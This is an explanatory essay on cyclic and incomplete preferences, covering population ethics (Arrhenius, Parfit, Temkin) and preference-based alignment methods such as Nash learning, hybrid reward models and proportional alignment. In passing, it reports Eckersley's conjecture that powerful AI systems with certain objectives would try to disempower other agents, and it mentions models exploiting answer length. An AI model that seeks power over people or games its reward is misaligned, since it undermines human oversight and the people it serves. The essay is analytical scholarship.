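If we draw each pair of numbers as an arrow from a central point, one answer beats another when the shorter turn from the first arrow to the second is anticlockwise. The arrows for Small, Large and Mixed are spread around the full circle, so each beats the next. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which b is the same positive number for every answer. All the arrows then point into the upper half of the plane, so the answers can't form a cycle.

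Longer lists divide into pairs of numbers, and the model adds up the scores from each pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that lists of 2n numbers can reproduce any table of pairwise scores among n answers. Working models instead use short lists whose size doesn't grow with the number of answers, so they can't reproduce some patterns. Implementations also usually scale each list, treated as a vector, to length 1. With that restriction, two numbers per answer can't match the rates above, because the majority for Small over Large is too lopsided compared with the others, but four numbers can.

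In experiments, the model learned cyclic preferences with nearly perfect accuracy, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The model also outperformed the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* identifies a weakness in this design. Suppose a fourth answer recommends 10,000 people at welfare 95, and raters prefer it to the other three. Two numbers per answer can't represent this. The fourth answer beats the others only if their arrows all lie within half a turn anticlockwise of its own, but the arrows of a cycle surround the centre, so they can't all lie on one side. The researchers prove that representing a cycle together with an answer that beats all its members takes at least four numbers per answer. They also prove that, for any fixed number of numbers per answer, some cycle is too complicated for the model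 to also represent an answer that beats all its members. This is a serious failing because a cycle among worse options is harmless only if the model recognises the best one.

Their solution is a hybrid model, which adds a Bradley–Terry score to the cyclic part:

$$s(x \text{ over } y) = \underbrace{r(x) - r(y)}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{v_x^{\top} W v_y}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

Here v is an answer's list of numbers and W is the fixed skew-symmetric matrix that combines two lists. If we give the three answers equal weight, the log-odds from the running example split as follows.

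| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small over Large | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Large over Mixed | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| Mixed over Small | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

The ranking part puts Small first, then Mixed, then Large, as the Bradley–Terry fit did. The cyclic part keeps the constant flow around the circle, which the fit ignored. An answer that beats all the others gets an r high enough to outweigh the cyclic part. In practice the researchers cap r to keep training stable, so this is guaranteed only if the cap is high enough.

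They tested the hybrid on artificial data with four answers per prompt, where three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned which answer was best. Half of the six pairs include that answer, so getting those right and guessing on the rest gives 75%. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers, and a general preference model with two numbers never learned the cycle.

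The hybrid's gains on real preference data were small. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports the share of questions in RewardBench 2 on which each model gave the right answer the top score. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the hybrid averaged 57.6%, the best general preference model 56.4% and the Bradley–Terry model 55.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the averages were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%, and the Bradley–Terry model beat the hybrid by 4 points on mathematics. Removing one of the hybrid's design features sometimes changed its average by about as much as the gaps between these averages, and in a few cases improved it.

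These gains also don't show how cyclic people's preferences are. The split into a ranking and a cycle is clean only if the lists of numbers average to zero across answers. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and the researchers acknowledge that the "cyclic" part had probably learned some of the ranking. A better score may also come from a more flexible model, and the benchmark mostly involves picking the best of four answers, which doesn't require representing a cycle.

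### Training as a game

A model of pairs gives the language model no single score to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, trains it through a game instead. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the answer that people would prefer. If π and π′ are their probabilities over answers, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \text{ over } \pi'),$$

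where P is the chance that a rater prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. With only Small, Mixed and Large to choose from, the solution is the maximal lottery, so a fully trained model would recommend Mixed in 57% of its answers, Small in 29% and Large in 14%.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is a single answer if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, barring ties, the top answers form a cycle, and the solution gives positive probability to at least three of them. Fully optimising a scalar reward tends to put all the probability on the top-scoring answer in both cases. Liu and colleagues see randomising as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it protects minorities only when there is no Condorcet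 winner. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to each of the others, the game gives that answer a probability of 1, whatever the other 49% prefer.

In practice, a language model can play against earlier versions of itself. Each round of training raises the probability of answers that tend to beat the current model's answers. If the model mostly recommends Small, Mixed gains; once Mixed is common, Large gains, and then Small again. The probabilities can keep cycling, so *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves convergence for the average of the models from all rounds, not for the last one. The paper's own method starts with extra weight on the ranking part of its hybrid and gradually brings in the cyclic part. With the smaller preference model, the language model trained this way won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 40.9% for ordinary self-play with Bradley–Terry preferences.

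Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares the model for the worst possible opponent, and a user is not an opponent. They propose a procedure that resembles revision. Start with an answer x, then draw a new answer y with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{U(x,y)},$$

where π_ref is the starting model and U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. If U is the log-odds and the three answers start out equally likely, a draft that recommends Small stays the same 38% of the time, changes to Mixed 57% of the time and changes to Large 4% of the time. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a process in which each draw depends only on the one before. Koriyama and Liang prove that its probabilities settle down to fixed values exponentially fast.

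The table compares the methods on the running example. Each measures strength of preference in log-odds, and the first three use the same penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Method | Small | Mixed | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer (average log-odds) | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Nash learning with the penalty | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| Nash learning without the penalty | 25% | 64% | 12% |

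The Markov chain and penalised Nash learning give similar results. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two nearly coincide when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, and that two rounds of either procedure then capture most of the effect. Here the cyclic part is large, but two steps of the chain still come close to its final values, giving 44% for Small, 35% for Mixed and 21% for Large.

The penalty matters more than the choice between these two methods. Small is the most common recommendation with the penalty, and Mixed is the most common without it. The result also depends on how preference is measured. Without the penalty, Nash learning gives Mixed 64% using log-odds and 57% using margins. It would give each answer a third if it counted only which answer wins each comparison.

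*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a general preference model to stop the language model from exploiting a single feature of good answers, such as length. The language model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the preference model compares them separately in each of three pairs of numbers. For each pair, the researchers average an answer's scores against the other seven. They then rescale these averages so that all three pairs have the same spread, and add them up. They also monitor how much of the variation comes from each pair. If one pair starts to dominate, they reduce its weight and increase the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

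Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method achieved a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for a closely related method with a Bradley–Terry reward. But the preference model alone can't explain the difference. Under two older training methods, replacing the Bradley–Terry model with a general preference model lowered the length-corrected win rate in all four comparisons, in one case from 42.6% to 39.5%, and made the answers longer. The separate rescaling and the monitor probably account for much of the gain.

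The method also loses the cycle within a group of answers, because it gives each answer one number. In a group containing Small, Mixed and Large once each, with a single pair of numbers, the average scores would rank Small first and Large last, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. The cycle can affect training only through changes in the rival answers that the language model produces from one round to the next.

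### What lotteries do to Arrhenius's theorems

In Arrhenius's simplest theorem, the cycle of Small, Mixed and Large violates Maximality. If the planner can also choose any lottery over the three, she has at least one option that no other beats, even though the three populations still form a cycle. Maximality then holds for the set of lotteries over any finite set of populations, but still fails for the populations alone.

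The planner must also decide what the margins measure, since no one is voting. If we use the net gain to people who exist in both populations, as in the beatpath example, the lottery gives Mixed an 89% chance, Small 10% and Large 1%. The beatpath method chose Small from the same numbers. Both methods use the strength of each preference, so the decision to use strengths does not by itself determine how to resolve a cycle.

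The normative theorem, which is about what it would be wrong to choose, is harder to avoid. The following test is an original calculation that adds Improved, the population of 10,000 people at welfare 3, and assumes that every pairwise win has the same margin.

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large, Improved | Mixed | 1/3 |
| Mixed | Small | Large, Improved | 1/3 |
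| Improved | Mixed, Large | Small | 1/3 |
| Large | Mixed | Small, Improved | 0 |

Small, Mixed and Improved form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a probability of one third. Large loses to two of them and beats only one, so it would lose to the lottery and gets a probability of zero.

If an option is permissible when the lottery gives it some chance and wrong otherwise, then Large is wrong and Mixed is permissible. This violates Normative Non-Anti Egalitarianism, which implies that if Large is wrong, so is Mixed. Podgorski's rule violated the same condition in much the same way. Other margins might give Large some weight, but that would violate Normative Egalitarian Dominance, since everyone could have had 3 instead of 2. The theorem guarantees that some condition will fail.

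A defender of lotteries could say instead that choosing any population outright is wrong and that only holding the lottery is permissible. All five conditions then hold as written, because four of them concern populations and Separate Satisfiability requires only that some action not be wrong. But the lottery will still produce one of the populations the planner was forbidden to choose. It is hard to see why choosing Mixed outright would be wrong while selecting it by rolling a die would not, if the outcome is the same.

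### After the draw

This difficulty also arises for a language model. Whichever answer it draws, a majority would exchange it for another. 60% would exchange Small for Mixed, 70% would exchange Mixed for Large, and 90% would exchange Large for Small. This majority averages 70% over the lottery, compared with 60% if the model always recommended Small. So if we care about how many people would object to the answer they get, we should always choose Small, which is also the answer we get by deleting the weakest majority.

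The defence of the lottery is that no competitor who chooses before the draw can expect to win more than half of the comparisons against it. A developer who always recommends Small, by contrast, will lose 60% of comparisons to a competitor who always recommends Mixed. This is a good reason to use the lottery if the aim is to have the better model on average over many conversations, but a weaker one for a planner who chooses once and must live with the result.

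The same distinction limits the lottery as a reply to the money pump. Brandl and Brandt argue that a person who could choose among all mixes would pick her most preferred one and not be tempted to exchange it. That is true until the lottery is drawn, but if she draws Mixed, she would rather have Large, and the trader can again charge her to swap.

A planner may even have reason to abandon the lottery before the draw. Suppose she rolls a seven-sided die and chooses Small on 1 or 2, Mixed on 3 to 6, and Large on 7. She could instead choose Mixed on 1 or 2, Large on 3 to 6, and Small on 7. Whatever the die shows, the second plan gives her a better population than the first. Applying the same change again gives a third plan that is better than the second on every roll, and applying it once more brings back the original plan, so the plans form a cycle just as the populations do.

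Fishburn's theory treats the first two plans as equally good, because it compares lotteries as if each had its own die. With the margins of the running example, φ violates independence by ranking a coin toss between Mixed and Large *below* one between Small and Large, although Mixed is better than Small. If both tosses used the same coin, the first would give a better outcome on heads and the same outcome on tails. Fishburn is comfortable treating risky options as bare probabilities only when the events behind them are causally independent, and he finds the independence axiom attractive when they are not.

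The objection is therefore stronger against a planner who rolls a single die than against a developer. When two language models answer separately, their draws are independent, so average win rates correctly describe how they compete. But these rates don't measure whether the person who receives an answer has reason to be satisfied with it.

Intransitive preferences also make the result depend on the procedure. If the planner first chooses between Small and Mixed, and then between the winner and Large, she ends up with Large. Starting with Mixed and Large leads to Small, and starting with Small and Large leads to Mixed. If she considers all three at once, she ends up with a lottery. LaValle and Fishburn prove more generally that several procedures for choosing in one or more stages agree when preferences are transitive but can lead to radically different solutions when they are not. They defend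 cyclic preferences but acknowledge that one can take this result as an argument for transitivity.

In practice, small errors in the estimated preferences can change the lottery completely. If the share of raters who prefer Mixed to Small fell from 60% to 51%, Mixed's probability would rise from 57% to 66%. At 49%, Small would become the Condorcet winner, and Mixed's probability would drop to zero. A survey of a few hundred raters can't reliably distinguish 51% from 49%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model removes this jump by pulling the result towards the starting model's probabilities.

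Researchers are still studying how reliable these methods are when the data is imperfect. Liu and colleagues mention a later study by Shi and colleagues (2025), which examines whether game-based training still favours the right answers when the preference rates are noisy. They also mention work by Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) that connects alignment methods to maximal lotteries. When a question has a correct answer, a cycle caused by noise would do more harm in game-based training than in a scalar model. The scalar model would average over the cycle and settle on one answer, while an unpenalised game would make the language model give at least three different answers to the same question, most of them wrong.

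## Leaving some comparisons undecided

A third approach, besides fitting a single score or keeping the cycle, is to keep transitivity and give up completeness. For some pairs, neither option is then better than the other, and they aren't equally good. Philosophers call such options incomparable or incommensurable.

### Imprecise equality

Parfit asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems greater, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were exactly equal, any composer slightly greater than Bach would also be a greater genius than Einstein. Parfit called such pairs imprecisely equal.

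Parfit held that some goods outrank any quantity of others. According to Arrhenius's result, this jump in value must fall between two neighbouring kinds of life. Imprecision helps to defend Parfit's view because, as Fanciullo explains in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, the result assumes that "not better than" is transitive, and imprecise equality violates this assumption. A successful writer's career may be no better than a banker's, and the banker's no better than a slightly less successful writer's, yet the first writer's career is better than the second's. Similarly, each population in a sequence could be no better than the next, even though the first is better than the last.

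At one point Parfit suggested that a gain in numbers never outweighs even a slight loss of quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, find this too radical, because it applies even if each person loses one second of pleasure and millions more people get to live. They also think Parfit doesn't explain why people hesitate or disagree when asked to compare Einstein and Bach, but nearly always call the larger of two neighbouring populations better.

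### A set of permissible rankings

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain this by replacing the one correct ranking with a set of permissible rankings, each based on a different reasonable way of weighing quality against numbers. One option is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking. If their order differs between rankings, the options are incomparable, but incomparability comes in degrees. An option that is higher in nearly all the rankings is "almost better".

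Their example has four populations of music lovers, each larger than the one before. The first listens to Bach, the second to Strauss, the third to the saxophonist Kenny G, and the fourth to the local army band. Every ranking has a point at which music becomes muzak, and the rankings differ only in where they put it. No number of extra listeners makes up for crossing that point, but between two populations on the same side of it, the larger one ranks higher.

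| Place | Muzak starts with the band | Muzak starts with Kenny G | Muzak starts with Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Second | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Third | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Fourth | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the band above Kenny G. But all three put Bach above the band. With n populations, the same construction places each population above its predecessor in all but one of n − 1 rankings. For Muñoz's hundred populations that is 98 rankings out of 99, though every ranking places the first population above the last. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that people mistake "almost better" for "better", and so make a small error in the same direction at each step.

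This has the structure of a Condorcet cycle with an extra option, and permissible rankings take the place of voters. If all three raters' rankings from the opening section are permissible, Small, Mixed and Large are incomparable with one another. If we exclude the total-welfare ranking, Small is better than Large, and Mixed is incomparable with both.

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, objects that incomparability isn't needed to block the repugnant conclusion. If we could turn "almost better" into "better" by adding more people, we could repair the sequence and reach the conclusion. The incomparability must therefore remain however many people we add. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, calls such incomparability persistent. Broome argues that it can persist only if there is a level of welfare at which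 no number of people would be better than the original population. Such a limit blocks the conclusion even if all populations are comparable.

He is right about the logic, and Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that any complete and transitive ranking of this kind needs a threshold. Their model lets them answer the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, because the rankings don't all place it at the same step. Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that vagueness is often the most natural diagnosis of such sequences. Hájek and Rabinowicz's model can also represent that view if each ranking stands for one way of making "better" precise.

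### Near-copies of the repugnant conclusion

Fanciullo argues that Parfit's view still leads to a conclusion almost as bad. We can make excellent lives shorter instead of drabber, and add enough people at each step to increase the total amount of excellent life. Because the quality never changes, he sees no room for imprecision, so each population is better than the last. We eventually reach a vast population of people who each live for one minute in ecstasy. We then give each of them a hundred drab years as well, and spread the minute of ecstasy over those years. This only adds something good to their lives, so the new population is better still. By transitivity, it is better than the original population of excellent lives. Fanciullo calls this the Slightly Less Repugnant Conclusion.

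The argument's weakest point is the claim that shortening a life changes only its quantity. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow for thresholds in a whole life, such as having strong enough ties to other people to flourish. Someone who lives for a minute can't flourish in this sense, however good the minute is. A defender of imprecision could therefore stop the argument early, but would have to accept that in some permissible rankings there is a point where no number of extra people makes up for a slightly shorter life.

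Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that another route leads to the repugnant conclusion. It alternates steps of Dominance Addition with steps that equalise welfare at a level above that of the worst off. To block the first kind, Hájek and Rabinowicz could allow a ranking that gives equality enormous weight. But consider these populations, with numbers chosen for illustration:

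| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| Original | 100 people at 50 |
| Unequal | 100 people at 60 and 100 people at 90 |
| Equal | 200 people at 55 |

Suppose one permissible ranking puts Original above Unequal because of the inequality in Unequal. Then Unequal is not better than Original. Equal is at least as good as Original, since it has more people, everyone is better off, and there is no inequality. If Unequal were better than Equal, it would also be better than Original. So Unequal can't be better than Equal, even though the two are the same size and everyone in Unequal is better off than anyone in Equal. This violates a weak version of the Pareto principle.

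One could avoid this by letting a ranking prefer Original only when everyone there has a fantastic life, and not because of equality. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find no principled reason to allow that preference but forbid one based on equality. Other reasons for rejecting the step, such as a critical level, would block the original sequence without incomparability.

They also ask what we should do when one option is almost better than another. If an option is higher on all but one of the permissible rankings, it seems we ought to choose it. But someone who starts with the Bach listeners and accepts every exchange for an almost better option will end up with the army band, which is below the Bach listeners on every ranking.

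### How many comparisons must stay open

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* applies the same idea to an AI system's objective. Eckersley proposed that when conflicting principles produce a cycle of comparisons, the system should use a partial order, which is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. He proved that this order must leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle undecided.

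Suppose the principles require x₁ to be better than x₂, x₂ better than x₃, and so on to xₙ, and also xₙ better than x₁. If we leave only the last comparison undecided, the others imply by transitivity that x₁ is better than xₙ. This decides the last comparison, but in the opposite direction to the one the principles require. The same argument applies whichever single comparison we leave undecided. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, makes the same point about Temkin's spectrum of pains.

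Leaving two comparisons undecided is enough, because this splits the cycle into two separate chains. For Small, Mixed and Large, we can therefore keep only one of the three verdicts.

| Verdict kept | Comparisons left open | Options that nothing beats |
|---|---|---|
| Small over Large | Mixed with Small, Mixed with Large | Small and Mixed |
| Large over Mixed | Small with Large, Small with Mixed | Large and Small |
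| Mixed over Small | Large with Mixed, Large with Small | Mixed and Large |

Leaving two comparisons open in a longer cycle splits it into two chains, and every comparison between the chains must then stay open too. Suppose that, among Rachels's 26 pains, we leave open F against G and R against S, and keep the verdict that Z is better than A. S is then better than Z, and so better than A. If A were also better than G, S would be better than R, a comparison we left open. By similar reasoning, the 12 pains from G to R are all incomparable with the other 14, which leaves 168 of the 325 pairs open. We can no longer say that a year of agony is better than a trillion years of G, a pain only six small steps milder.

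A partial order has no cycles, so Maximality holds for any finite set. But Arrhenius's conditions require definite verdicts, and the system gives none on the open pairs. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction". Leaving pairs open doesn't avoid the theorem about wrong choices. Suppose we still rank Small above Large, add Improved (10,000 people at 3), and call a choice wrong only if some available option is better. Choosing Large is then wrong because Improved is better, but choosing Mixed remains permissible, which violates Normative Non-Anti Egalitarianism.

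### Probabilities over rankings

Eckersley's second proposal gives the system a probability for each complete ranking. He justifies this by supposing that a correct ranking exists but we don't know which it is. Hájek and Rabinowicz use the same arithmetic, but they hold that several rankings are acceptable and that there is nothing further to find out.

Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n requirements in a cycle. The probabilities of violating each requirement must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/n or more:

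$$\max_i P(\text{requirement } i \text{ fails}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}.$$

For Small, Mixed and Large, the lowest possible maximum is one third. A system reaches it by giving equal probability to the three raters' rankings from the opening section, since each ranking violates a different requirement.

The probabilities in a chain of comparisons also constrain one another. If the system assigns a 90% probability to Large being better than Mixed and an 80% probability to Mixed being better than Small, the probability that either claim is false is at most 30%. The system must therefore assign a probability of at least 70% to Large being better than Small.

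Long cycles allow much more confidence in each judgment. With 26 pains the bound is 1/26, so a system could assign a probability of 96% to every judgment in the cycle while assigning 100% to at least one of them being false. This matters if engineers want the system to call one option better whenever the probability that it is better exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the system can never produce a cycle of 20 or fewer options, but it could produce one among the 26 pains. No threshold below 100% rules out cycles of every length.

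### Acting on an open comparison

A system that leaves some comparisons undecided still has to act, and Eckersley doesn't think any way of doing so is ideal. It could treat incomparable options as equally good, but this can contradict the comparisons it has decided. If Small is better than Large and Mixed can't be compared with either, treating Mixed as equal to both implies that Small and Large are equal.

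Asking a person works well when she has information the system lacks, but she may be unable to decide for the same reason as the system. Someone who declines to choose may not know which option is better, may be indifferent, or may have aims that she can't trade off against each other. Eckersley observed that existing systems recognised only the first two cases and were still designed to build a complete ranking.

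The system could also do nothing, although in a hospital, leaving a bed empty is a decision about who gets treated. Handfield describes a more careful version of this rule, studied by the economist Michael Mandler, in which you keep what you have unless the alternative is strictly better. Suppose a planner accepts only that Mixed is better than Small, and finds Large incomparable with both. If she trades freely between incomparable options, she may exchange Mixed for Large and then Large for Small, which leaves her with a worse option than she started with. Mandler's rule prevents this, but it makes the result depend on which option she starts with.

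Unlike drawing from a maximal lottery, choosing at random among the options that nothing beats guarantees that no available option is better than the one chosen. But repeated random choices can lead to a worse option in the same way as free trading. The system could instead search for a clearly better option, such as 10,000 people at 95, but this takes time and there may be no such option.

Probabilities over rankings make more precise rules possible. For example, the system could choose the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Suppose the system gives the average-welfare ranking a probability of 50%, the total-welfare ranking 30% and the limited-aggregation ranking 20%. Small is most likely to be best, leading Large by 20 percentage points. The system chooses Small if the required margin is 10 points, and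 asks a person if it is 25.

Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful systems whose open-ended objectives are certain would almost always try to disempower other agents, while systems with uncertain objectives would do so only if those agents threatened a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty may not do much to prevent this if every ranking the system considers possible favours having more resources.

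### Reward models that abstain, and answers in proportion

Engineers can leave some comparisons undecided with an ordinary reward model by ignoring small differences in score. The Bradley–Terry fit to the invented rates scored Small at 0.41, Mixed at −0.14 and Large at −0.28. If engineers rank two options only when their scores differ by more than 0.6, a predicted majority of 65%, Small ranks above Large and both comparisons with Mixed stay undecided. Those two undecided comparisons match the minimum in Eckersley's theorem. But a small difference in score may mean that raters find two answers equally good or that they strongly disagree. Engineers can tell these cases apart by keeping several reward functions and ranking answers only when all of the functions agree, as in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model.

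Another approach keeps the disagreement and gives each view a share of the answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a language model to give each answer about as often as raters rank it first. They call this population-proportional alignment. Pairwise data don't reveal how many raters rank an answer first, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks an answer first will choose it over every rival, so the share who do so can't exceed its lowest win rate, u. The method makes each answer's probability proportional to this limit:

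$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_M}.$$

In the example with three raters, each answer's lowest win rate is one third, so each answer gets a third of the probability, which is also the share of raters who rank it first. The invented rates give limits of 40% for Small, 30% for Mixed and 10% for Large. These add up to only 80%, which could not happen if every rater had a transitive ranking. The method's guarantees assume that every rater does.

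The limits can also be too generous. Suppose half the raters rank three answers x, z, y and the other half rank them y, z, x. Every pairwise rate is 50%, so each answer gets a third of the probability, including z, which nobody ranks first. A population divided equally among all six possible rankings would produce the same rates. No method that uses only pairwise rates can tell these populations apart, so none can be exactly proportional in every case.

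Kim and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies four axioms:

- Moving an answer up in raters' rankings never makes it less likely.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule favours it.
- Each answer's probability is at least a certain fraction, α, of the share of raters who rank it first. The fraction depends on the data.
- A group can gain only a limited amount by misreporting its preferences. If a fifth of the raters share a favourite, they can't raise its probability above 60%.

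Standard RLHF and Nash learning both violate the last two. Maximal lotteries, which Nash learning computes, also violate the first. In the running example, more support for Small lowered its probability.

No rule can both guarantee proportionality and always choose the Condorcet winner, because always choosing that winner can leave a large minority with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards answers with higher limits. When this setting is at its extreme, the rule always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one.

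They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, and then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the results with the setting at zero, where the rule is most proportional. Win rates are measured against a random choice of film in the first test and against the original language model in the second. An α of 50% means that the worst-served group's favourite appears half as often as the group's share would require.

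| Test | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 49% |
| Films | Standard RLHF | 78% | 0% |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 62% | 9% |
| Favourite colours | Direct preference optimisation | 86% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76% | 14% |
| Level of expertise | Direct preference optimisation | 77% | 13% |
| Style of answer | Proportional | 84% | 50% |
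| Style of answer | Direct preference optimisation | 85% | 38% |

Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 points for films and 24 for colours. It lowered the win rate by about one point for expertise and style, but it also barely changed α for expertise. The expertise and style tests are less reliable, because GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and judged which group each answer suited. Even for colours, where the researchers could measure the probabilities directly, the worst-served group received only 9% of its proportional share.

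## Are the cycles in real data noise, disagreement or something more?

How to treat a cycle depends on whether it came from mistakes, from disagreement between raters, or from individuals whose own judgments form a cycle even after careful reflection. Only the last would support Temkin and Rachels. These explanations predict different patterns in the data.

### How many cycles mistakes produce

Suppose a rater's true ranking of three answers is x, y, z, and she gets each comparison right with probability q, independently of the others. Her judgments form a cycle if she gets only x against z wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q). They also form one if she gets only x against z right, which has probability q(1 − q)². Together these give

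$$P(\text{cycle}) = q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q).$$

If she judges the same pair twice, her answer changes when she is right once and wrong once, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). Mistakes should therefore produce cycles at half the rate at which repeated judgments change.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of repeated judgments. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%) and changed their judgment in the other 32%. This corresponds to a q of 80%, and by the formula, mistakes alone would then produce cycles in about 16% of groups of three. We can't check this prediction on the same data, because each question had only two answers.

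The 16% figure is rough because there were so few comparisons. The true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%, which would put the cycle rate between 11% and 22%. Some people may have changed their minds over the three days rather than made a mistake. People could also answer that the two responses were "about the same", and the researchers seem to have counted that answer as a change when someone gave it the second time.

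The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. In the retest, people stood by 74% of their "much better" judgments but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones, which gives cycle rates of 13% and 21%. Within a group of three answers, the best and worst are usually the easiest to tell apart. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time about neighbouring answers and, as the Bradley–Terry model then implies, 84% of the time about the best and worst. Cycles then occur 15% of the time, but the formula, which halves the average rate of change, gives 18%.

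Mistakes also affect the direction of cycles and how often they recur. The cycle that takes one mistake runs in the opposite direction to the cycle that takes two. At a q of 80%, their probabilities are 12.8% and 3.2%, so four cycles in five run the same way. If the rater judges all three pairs twice, the probability that she produces the same cycle both times is only 1.7%. A rater whose sincere judgments form a cycle would repeat it every time. A cycle that one person repeats is therefore much better evidence against noise than a cycle that appears once.

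### Telling disagreement from circular judgment

When many people judge the same pairs, or one person judges them many times, we can measure how often each option is preferred. *Weak stochastic transitivity* means that if at least half the choices favour x over y, and at least half favour y over z, then at least half favour x over z. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires the share for x over z to be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because the score gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z.

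Neither condition tells us whether individual raters are transitive. In Condorcet's example every rater has a ranking, yet the majorities violate weak stochastic transitivity. Psychologists therefore also use a triangle test, which rests on the fact that any ranking agrees with one or two of the three judgments in a cycle. If every choice comes from some ranking, then

$$1 \;\le\; P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) + P(z \text{ over } x) \;\le\; 2.$$

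With up to five options, if the rates pass this test for every group of three, some mixture of rankings could have produced them. The table shows the results of both tests for four sets of rates. The second row is the running example, with Small, Large and Mixed as x, y and z.

| x over y | y over z | z over x | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 200% | Fails | Passes |
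| 90% | 70% | 60% | 220% | Fails | Fails |
| 60% | 95% | 40% | 195% | Holds | Passes |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 220% | Holds | Fails |

Raters who each have a consistent ranking can produce cyclic majorities, but they can't explain the running example, which fails both tests. In the last row, the majorities rank x first, y second and z third, yet if every rater judged all three pairs, at least a fifth of them gave cyclic judgments.

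A sum above 200% doesn't prove that anyone meant to judge in a circle. If raters with rankings make mistakes equally often on every pair, the mistakes move all three rates towards 50% and can't push the sum above 200%. But if everyone ranks x, y, z and compares neighbours perfectly, while 20% mistakenly prefer z to x, the rates are 100%, 100% and 20%, which add up to 220%. The rates alone can't rule this out, though it would be odd for people to find the widest gap the hardest to judge.

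The triangle test also misses many cycles. If a third of the raters always judged in a circle, and the rest divided equally among the six possible rankings, the sum would be exactly 200%, which is not above the limit. In small samples, a sum above the limit may be due to chance. In the running example, the sum would be 2.7 standard errors above the limit with a hundred independent judgments of each pair, but only 1.9 with fifty, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

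### Do individual people choose in circles?

The 17 cycles among Kenneth May's 62 students all ran in the same direction, which Fishburn took as evidence that some cycles are not careless mistakes. Mistakes around a shared ranking would also favour one direction, but not this strongly. If all the students had the same ranking and made independent mistakes equally often on every pair, 17 or more cycles with none in the other direction would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such studies, whatever the rate of mistakes.

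The best-known experiment is the psychologist Amos Tversky's, from 1969. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He selected eight students whose earlier choices suggested a cycle and had them judge each pair twenty times. Several tended to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. This is the same pattern as in Rachels's spectrum of pains, with chances in place of intensity and prizes in place of duration.

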